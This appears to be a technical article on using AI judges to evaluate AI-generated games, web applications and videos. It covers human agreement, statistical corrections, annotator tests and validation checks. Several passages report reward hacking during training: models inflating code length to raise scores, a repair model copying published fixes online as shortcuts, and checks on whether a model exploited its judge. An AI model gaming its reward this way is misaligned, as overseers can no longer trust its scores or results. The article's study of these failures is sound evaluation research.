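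Revision alone doesn't explain the loss, because revising with general instructions left the human rating almost unchanged. The checklist runs damaged parts of the games that had worked. Players had graded each starting game on stability, playability, visual quality and interactive feedback, and 88 of the 120 median grades were B or better. After three revisions, 60 of those 88 grades were still B or better in the checklist runs, compared with 80 in the runs with player feedback. Only nine of the 22 playability grades stayed at that level in the checklist runs. The starting games already scored about 88 on the checklist, so the revisions were probably aimed at the few remaining points and made the rest of the game worse.

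This grader was a functional checklist, not an omni-modal judge, and its scores had almost no relation to what players liked. An omni-modal judge that agrees with people more often should reduce this kind of failure. It would also make different errors, and a coding model might learn to improve the title screen instead of fixing the game.

Player feedback had a milder circularity. Of the 420 final ratings in those runs, 159 came from people who had already given feedback on the same task with the same coding program. They didn't know which method had produced which version, but they could have favoured games that included their own suggestions. Without their ratings, player feedback still leads the checklist runs, but by 3.7 points instead of 8.9 with Codex and 5.0 instead of 7.9 with OpenCode.

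### Training on evidence from running programs

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. This puts more pressure on the judge than a single choice between drafts, because the model can learn what earns a high score and do it every time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named the resulting problem overoptimization. Past a certain point, further training against a reward model makes the real result worse, as does picking the best of many samples.

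Chi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to build web applications with two different reward models, one that scored only the code and one that scored only the interaction trace. To save money, they recorded the traces with a program that clicked at random. Both runs also penalised failed builds. On 600 test requests, the model trained with the trace reward wrote 35.7% less code, and 11.5% of its applications failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the model trained with the code reward.

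Characters and failed builds can be counted without a judge, so these gains are solid. It is less certain that the applications were better, because each model scored higher on the reward model that had trained it. The researchers therefore used a separate rubric-based AI judge, which they had calibrated to Arena's data. Under this judge, the trace-trained model gained 6.72 percentage points in win rate over the original Qwen3.5-9B, counting only applications that built and rendered. No people voted on the results. The training also left out games, because random clicking plays them badly, and the traces had no sound.

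The same researchers also tested, without training a model, whether playing a broken game helps a model repair it. GPT 5.6 Luna tried to repair each game and checked its own work. It fixed 75.5% of broken requirements within five attempts when it could play the game, and 55.4% when it could only read the code. The grader was GPT 5.6 Sol, a stronger model from the same family, so no human confirmed these figures either. The advantage persisted when Sol graded the repairs from code alone, so it is less likely to be the result of a grader favouring evidence from play.

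*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found a similar problem with rewards based on code and screenshots. Models learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer styling and scripts. The paper also tested an interactive judge, which plans a list of actions, runs them in a browser and compares sampled frames and the code with a checklist. With this judge, the length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

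The team then used the interactive judge to filter training examples. A partly trained version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four answers to each request, and the team trained it further on the answers that passed. The model's score on the team's own human-evaluation benchmark rose from 78 to 84. This is the best evidence here that selecting training examples with a judge can lead to web applications that people rate more highly, although this judge, unlike AVR-Eval, had a checklist and a working browser.

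### Training a video generator on VA-Judger

Huang and colleagues provide the only case with both sound and human confirmation. They used VA-Judger to train LTX-2, an open generator of video with sound. For each request, LTX-2 made eight clips, and VA-Judger compared all 28 possible pairs. A clip's reward was its average score over its seven comparisons. The researchers used the audio quality score to train the part of the generator that makes sound, the video quality score to train the part that makes pictures, and the other three scores to train both.

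Twenty adults then chose the best of three clips for each of 200 requests:

| Generator | Share of 4,000 choices |
|---|---|
| LTX-2 trained with VA-Judger | 62.30% |
| LTX-2 trained with OmniNFT | 27.63% |
| Original LTX-2 | 10.08% |

OmniNFT, an earlier method, uses separate automatic metrics as the reward. With three options, guessing would give each generator 33%, so the VA-Judger version's 62.30% is a stronger result than a 62% win rate between two. If people kept the same proportions when choosing between two clips, the VA-Judger version would beat the original about 86% of the time and the OmniNFT version about 69% of the time.

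VA-Judger agreed with people on only about two thirds of test pairs, so a judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for training. Its errors can partly cancel out over many comparisons, as they do in a ranking of models. The training was fairly short, at 400 updates, and the vote doesn't show what would happen with longer training.

The generator trained with VA-Judger came first on 17 of 20 automatic metrics, but its timing error between sound and picture rose from 0.430 to 0.592, while OmniNFT's fell to 0.226. Huang and colleagues point out that OmniNFT had trained on this metric directly. That explains OmniNFT's low error, but not why the error increased after training with VA-Judger.

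The cause of the timing result is unclear. The judge's weakness at assessing timing may explain it, since VA-Judger is a trained version of Qwen3-Omni, but the timing error fell to 0.335 when the researchers used the untrained Qwen3-Omni as the reward. People still preferred the VA-Judger version overall, but someone training a generator for rhythm games would need to measure timing separately. The human vote didn't include the generator trained with the untrained judge, so it doesn't show how much VA-Judger's own training contributed.

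### Keeping a reward useful

Some rewards include checks that block the crudest exploits. *ReLook* (2025), a method for training models to write web pages, takes its reward from a vision-language model that scores screenshots, but the reward is zero if any screenshot fails. The share of attempts that rendered properly rose from about 40% to about 80% during training. *CogEvol* (2026), which generates interactive teaching pages, gives 40% of the reward to visual quality and 30% to content, both judged by models. The remaining 30% depends on what happens when a program operates the page's controls, so a page with buttons that don't work would lose marks however good it looked.

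*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves. In its clearest example, the team trained a model to repair software and rewarded repairs that passed executable tests. The model sometimes found the published fix online instead of working one out, so the team added a monitor that penalised such shortcuts and updated it during training as new ones appeared. Across three benchmarks, successes that used a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while successes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

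The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the monitored model would have looked worse on the tests alone. But the monitor also determined which successes were free of shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed would have counted as a legitimate success, which is a smaller version of AVR-Agent's problem.

People can check whether a model is exploiting its judge by judging the model's output themselves at several stages of training. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) did this for a model that learned to code animations with rewards from one vision-language model and was tested with another. Human agreement with the AI judge was 100% for the original model's animations, 88.2% after it had learned from examples and 88.7% after reinforcement learning. The paper reports no clear evidence that the model exploited the judge, and the fact that agreement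 didn't fall during reinforcement learning supports this. The earlier drop may simply mean that better animations are harder to judge. Even so, the 100% agreement on the original model's animations would have been a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on the trained model's.

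## When can the judge replace human raters?

The best judges agree with about 69% of ordinary votes from Code Arena. That can be enough to tell which of two systems is better, if the judge compares many of their games. A single comparison isn't reliable enough to decide between two particular games, because the judge would be wrong nearly a third of the time. Whether a judge can reject broken games depends on how many faults it catches, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

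For a single pair, asking more people helps more than running the judge again. If each person picks the better game 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five people is right 84% of the time.

A judge's usefulness for rejecting broken games also depends on how common they are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 games are broken, and the judge catches 75% of the broken games and accepts 81% of the working ones, the rates for the video judge in *SWE-Game* on single behaviours. It then rejects about 150 broken games and about 150 working ones, and accepts the other 50 broken games. Rejecting a working game hardly matters if the coding model can write another draft, but it matters a lot in a benchmark that gives rejected games a score of zero.

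### How errors shrink a win rate

Suppose people prefer system A's game to system B's in a share *p* of pairs, and the judge makes the same choice as people with probability *a*, whichever system they prefer. The judge picks A when it is right about a win for A or wrong about a win for B:

judge's win rate for A = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) = ½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½)

With p = 0.60 and a = 0.69, this is 0.414 + 0.124 = 0.538. A still leads, but its margin over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 3.8. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's strength relative to B falls from 1.5 to 1.16, so a leaderboard built on the judge's verdicts makes the systems look more alike than they are.

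To have an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 194 human votes or about 1,360 judge verdicts. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so the evaluator needs about (10 / 3.8)² ≈ 7 times as many verdicts as votes.

Those figures assume that the pairs are independent, for example because each uses a new request. *ORAV* drew its 3,280 comparisons of five video generators from only 350 tasks, so it calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. Treating every comparison as independent could have made the intervals too narrow.

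An evaluator who knows *a* can reverse the formula:

p = (judge's win rate − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

Here the estimated share of pairs in which people preferred A is 0.228 / 0.38 = 0.60. The correction restores the size of A's lead, but dividing by 0.38 also enlarges the random error, so the result is no more precise. The estimate is also sensitive to *a*. If the judge's real accuracy were 65%, the same 53.8% would mean that people preferred A in about 63% of pairs.

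### When the judge favours one system

The ranking can reverse if the judge's accuracy depends on which system people preferred. Let a_A be its accuracy when they preferred A, and a_B its accuracy when they preferred B:

judge's win rate for A = p × a_A + (1 − p) × (1 − a_B)

Suppose p is still 0.60, but a_A is 0.61 and a_B is 0.81, perhaps because B's games have more polished graphics. The judge still agrees with people on 69% of pairs (0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.81), but it picks A in only 44.2% of pairs, so it ranks B first. A would need about 74% of human votes for this judge to rank the two equally.

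Judging more pairs makes the wrong ranking more likely. With 100 pairs, A has about a 10% chance of coming out ahead by luck. With 1,000, the chance falls to about 0.01%, and the evaluator gets a narrow confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

Errors this large do occur. Judges and people differed by 16 points on GPT-5.6 Sol's videos in *VibeVideoBench*, enough to turn a system with 42% of human votes into a winner with 58% of the judges' votes.

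*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's true and false positive rates (a_A and 1 − a_B in this example) in the estimate. According to the paper, results can be biased when a judge performs unevenly across the test set. A judge might do well on puzzle games and badly on rhythm games, so an evaluator should measure its accuracy for each system and, where possible, for each kind of content.

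### The alternative annotator test

People disagree with each other too, so 69% could be good or poor. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide. They check whether a judge represents a group of people about as well as a member of the group does. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too. The evaluator then follows these steps:

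1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as the person left out.
3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check that the judge does no worse than the person by more than a set margin, written ε.
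5. Repeat this for every person and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin accounts for the judge being cheaper than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose three people and a judge compare 100 pairs of games. All three people agree on 70 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 60 of those. On the other 30, the people split two to one, and the judge agrees with the majority on 22. On average, two people agree with each other on 80% of pairs, and the judge agrees with any one person on about 77%.

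The judge does worse than the left-out rater only on the ten pairs where all three raters agreed and the judge chose differently. It does better on pairs where the left-out rater disagreed with the other two and the judge agreed with them. On all other pairs they tie, either because the judge and the left-out rater made the same choice or because the other two raters split.

| Person left out | Judge closer to the others | Person closer to the others | p-value, ε = 0.1 | p-value, ε = 0.15 |
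|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 pairs | 10 pairs | 0.068 | 0.004 |
| Second | 7 pairs | 10 pairs | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Third | 9 pairs | 10 pairs | 0.021 | 0.001 |

For the first person, the average difference is (10 − 6) / 100 = 0.04 in the person's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.40. With a margin of 0.1,

t = (0.04 − 0.1) / (0.40 / √100) = −1.5

which gives the p-value of 0.068. The recommended correction for three tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to between 0.009 and 0.027, depending on the rank of the p-value. The judge therefore beats nobody with a margin of 0.1 and everybody with a margin of 0.15. With 200 pairs in the same proportions, it would pass with either. An evaluator should choose the margin and the number of pairs before looking at the results.

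In the original study, the judges had the most trouble comparing two chatbot conversations, the task most similar to comparing games. None of the six models passed on this dataset, although GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time. The dataset had only 120 items, and those models are now old.

A judge can pass the test and still favour one system, because the test gives the same result whichever system the judge's errors favour. The judge in the example disagrees with the majority on 18 of the 100 pairs. The win rate stays correct if nine of those errors favour each system, but it is wrong by 18 points if all 18 favour the same one.

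### When each pair has different raters

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people judge every pair, which voting sites rarely meet. Each item still needs labels from at least three people, so Code Arena's single vote per pair is not enough.

The test repeatedly resamples the items and draws three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and measures how much chance-corrected agreement among the labels changes. By default, agreement may drop by a margin of 10% of human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06, so agreement may fall to about 0.34. The judge passes if the drop is within the margin in at least 95% of the samples.

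Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard reasoning prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers checked the test itself on one set of images with known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

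On some questions, human raters agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement was 0.12 on which of two landing pages they preferred and 0.04 on which of two generated videos they preferred. If raters choose each option equally often, two people agree on about 56% of the landing page pairs and 52% of the video pairs. A judge that answers at random can start to pass the test when human agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, or about 60% of pairs. If raters agree less than that, the evaluator could ask a narrower question, such as which game is easier to control.

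Human agreement was much higher in the study of gameplay videos by Varghese and colleagues, where raters scored how far an AI agent had got. Six people had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.624, and adding the judge as a seventh rater lowered it to 0.605. The drop is small partly because only six of the 21 pairs of raters include the judge, so agreement between the judge and a person was probably around 0.56. That is still fairly close to the human level, but the task was rating progress rather than choosing the better game.

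### Correcting the judge with a few human votes

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model verdicts with a small random sample of human ones. The people's votes show how far the judge's win rate is off, and the evaluator applies that correction to the rest:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs + (people's win rate − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs)

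Take the judge that favoured system B. It compares 2,200 pairs, and people vote on 200 of them chosen at random, with these results:

| | Judge picked A | Judge picked B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People picked A | 73 | 47 | 120 |
| People picked B | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 88 | 112 | 200 |

On these pairs, people chose A 60% of the time and the judge chose it 44%. On the other 2,000 pairs, the judge chose A 44.2% of the time. The corrected win rate is 44.2% + (60% − 44%) = 60.2%, so A is back in first place. The evaluator could make this correction without knowing why the judge favoured B.

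However, the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.9 points, while the 200 human votes alone give 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The judge disagrees with people so often that including its verdicts at full weight makes the estimate less precise.

A refined version, known as PPI++, reduces the judge's influence with a weight λ:

corrected win rate = people's win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs)

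Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. The best value here is about 0.37, which lowers the standard error to 3.2 points. About 237 human votes alone would give the same precision, so the judge's 2,000 extra verdicts help as much as about 37 more human votes would.

There is a simple limit on the saving. Suppose the two systems are equally good, the judge's errors favour neither, and its verdicts are free and unlimited. The correlation between a verdict and a vote is then 2a − 1, and the best correction removes a share (2a − 1)² of the variance. The share of human votes still needed is

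1 − (2a − 1)² = 4a(1 − a)

| Judge's agreement with a vote | Human votes still needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 96% |
| 69% | 86% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 85% | 51% |
| 90% | 36% |

A judge that agrees with 69% of human votes saves only about one human vote in seven if the evaluator wants an unbiased result. To halve the number of human votes needed, the judge would have to agree with about 85% of them.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a related limit for tests with right and wrong answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In experiments, the savings were even smaller. The theorem doesn't apply directly to preferences between games, but it also suggests that a judge saves a great deal of human work only if it is very accurate or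 if the evaluator accepts some bias.

The human sample is useful even when it saves little. In the example, the judge and the people differ by 16 points on the same 200 pairs, which is more than four standard errors. This is strong evidence of favouritism that more judge verdicts alone would not have revealed.

### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

A judge's scores can be consistent but wrong. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much its judge's scores varied and how far they were from people's. Coding agents built 2D games in the Godot game engine and supplied recorded key presses and mouse actions to demonstrate them. A program replayed these inputs and captured two frames per second, without sound. GPT-5.5 scored the frames against a rubric that the agents had not seen.

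To test repeatability, the researchers ran the judge ten times on the same frames from card games and simulations. The reported standard deviations were 0.0036 to 0.0050 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the frames were fixed, these figures don't include variation between separate plays of a game.

They then compared the judge with people on games written by one coding model, Kimi-K2.6. The last four columns show how many points higher or lower the judge scored each category than people did.

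| Games | People's score | Judge's score | Mechanics | Content depth | Functional visuals | Art and presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card games | 18.75 | 18.48 | +2.33 | +1.50 | −6.10 | −0.67 |
| Idle games | 32.89 | 41.65 | +6.25 | +12.19 | −3.12 | +11.50 |
| Racing games | 17.42 | 19.81 | −2.92 | +3.44 | −8.33 | +8.20 |
| All | 22.69 | 26.02 | +1.92 | +5.38 | −5.87 | +5.80 |

The judge's total for idle games was almost nine points too high. Averaging ten runs would reduce the random error to less than 0.2 points but would not close that gap. The totals for card games nearly match only because errors in different categories cancel out.

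If the judge is equally lenient towards both games, the leniency cancels out in a comparison, but errors that differ by category might not. This judge overrates content and underrates functional visuals, so it could pick a game with plenty of content and unclear feedback over a smaller game that people find easier to read.

Luo and colleagues correctly conclude that their ranking is robust to repeated judging, but repetition wouldn't reveal a consistent bias toward one system. The top two systems, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 41.46 and 39.49. If the judge overscored Opus by two points relative to GPT-5.5, their order would be wrong. The human comparison, which the researchers describe as a preliminary check, can't rule that out because it covered only about 13 games, all made by a different model.

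*ORAV* has a similar gap. Its ranking of five generators stayed the same under 12 ways of analysing the results, such as counting conflicting verdicts as ties or leaving them out. All 12 analyses used the same judge's verdicts, so any favouritism in those verdicts would affect all of them.

### What human and model judging cost

Published costs for judging recordings are hard to find. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements of text, or four cents each. Prices have changed since then, and video with sound uses far more tokens than a short text.

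The time people spend voting gives a rough estimate of what human raters cost. At Code Arena's median of 188 seconds per vote, 200 votes would take about ten hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each vote would cost just over $1, not counting recruitment and training.

In the example with 69% accuracy, it took about seven judge verdicts to match one human vote. A judge whose errors favour neither system is cheaper than people if each comparison costs less than about 15 cents. That price has to include running and recording both games and, for AVR-Eval, eight model answers per pair.

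Each extra pair also needs two more games. Detecting A's lead takes about 2,720 games with the judge and 388 with human voters. If a coding agent works for an hour on each game, building the games could easily cost more than the human votes would have.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Five systems form ten pairs, and 20 form 190. The Bradley-Terry model helps because it doesn't need results for every pair. Scoring each game separately avoids this growth, but the same paper warns that such scores may miss small differences and shift when the judge model changes.

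### Tests before relying on the judge

Each row below gives a condition for trusting the judge and a test of it.

| Condition | Test | Reason not to rely on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| It matches people on this kind of content | Collect human votes on a random sample of the same kind of pairs | It fails the annotator test, or its errors favour one system |
| It rejects broken games | Pair working games with copies that contain a planted fault | It often picks the faulty copy |
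| The order of the candidates doesn't decide the result | Judge every pair in both orders | Many verdicts change |
| It uses the sound | Pair a recording with a silent copy of itself | It picks the original about half the time |
| The winner works | Run executable checks on rules, controls and progress | Winners often fail the checks |
| It can still judge the latest games | Collect new human votes when the generators improve | Its agreement with people has fallen |
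| It can identify its doubtful verdicts | Have people review close and conflicting verdicts, plus some others | It is wrong about as often on the others |

For the first test, 200 votes would be enough to detect a large bias between two systems, as in the example above. At least three people should vote on about 100 of the pairs, so that the evaluator can also measure human-human agreement and run one of the annotator tests. People should play the games with the sound on if the eventual users will.

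Planted faults should range from a frozen screen to a door that never opens. Because both copies are of the same game, better graphics or music can't explain the verdict. If the judge picks the working copy in all 60 pairs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of such pairs. With 20 out of 20, the evaluator can only be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 14%. Neither result applies to kinds of fault that the evaluator didn't plant.

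The test with silent copies can be small too. If the order is chosen at random for each pair, a judge that ignores the sound has only about a 4% chance of picking the original in 59 or more of 100 pairs. Passing this test doesn't show that the judge would notice late sound, so the test with a delayed soundtrack is still needed to check that.

The evaluator should validate the judge again as the generator improves, because the judge's agreement with people can fall, as it did in the study of coded animations. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, treat future-proofing as a property of trained judges that needs its own test. The evaluator should also repeat the tests when the judge changes. Luo and colleagues list changes to a model behind its API as a risk for *GameCraft-Bench*.

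People should also review a random sample of the verdicts the judge seems sure of, because it can be wrong in both orders and by a wide margin. Suppose the judge compares 1,000 pairs and people review the 300 with close or conflicting verdicts. They could also review 100 of the remaining 700, chosen at random. If they disagree with the judge on nine of those 100, its error rate on the 700 is probably between 5% and 16%. Reviewing only the 300 doubtful pairs would give no estimate of that rate, and those pairs would be an unrepresentative sample for correcting the overall win rate.
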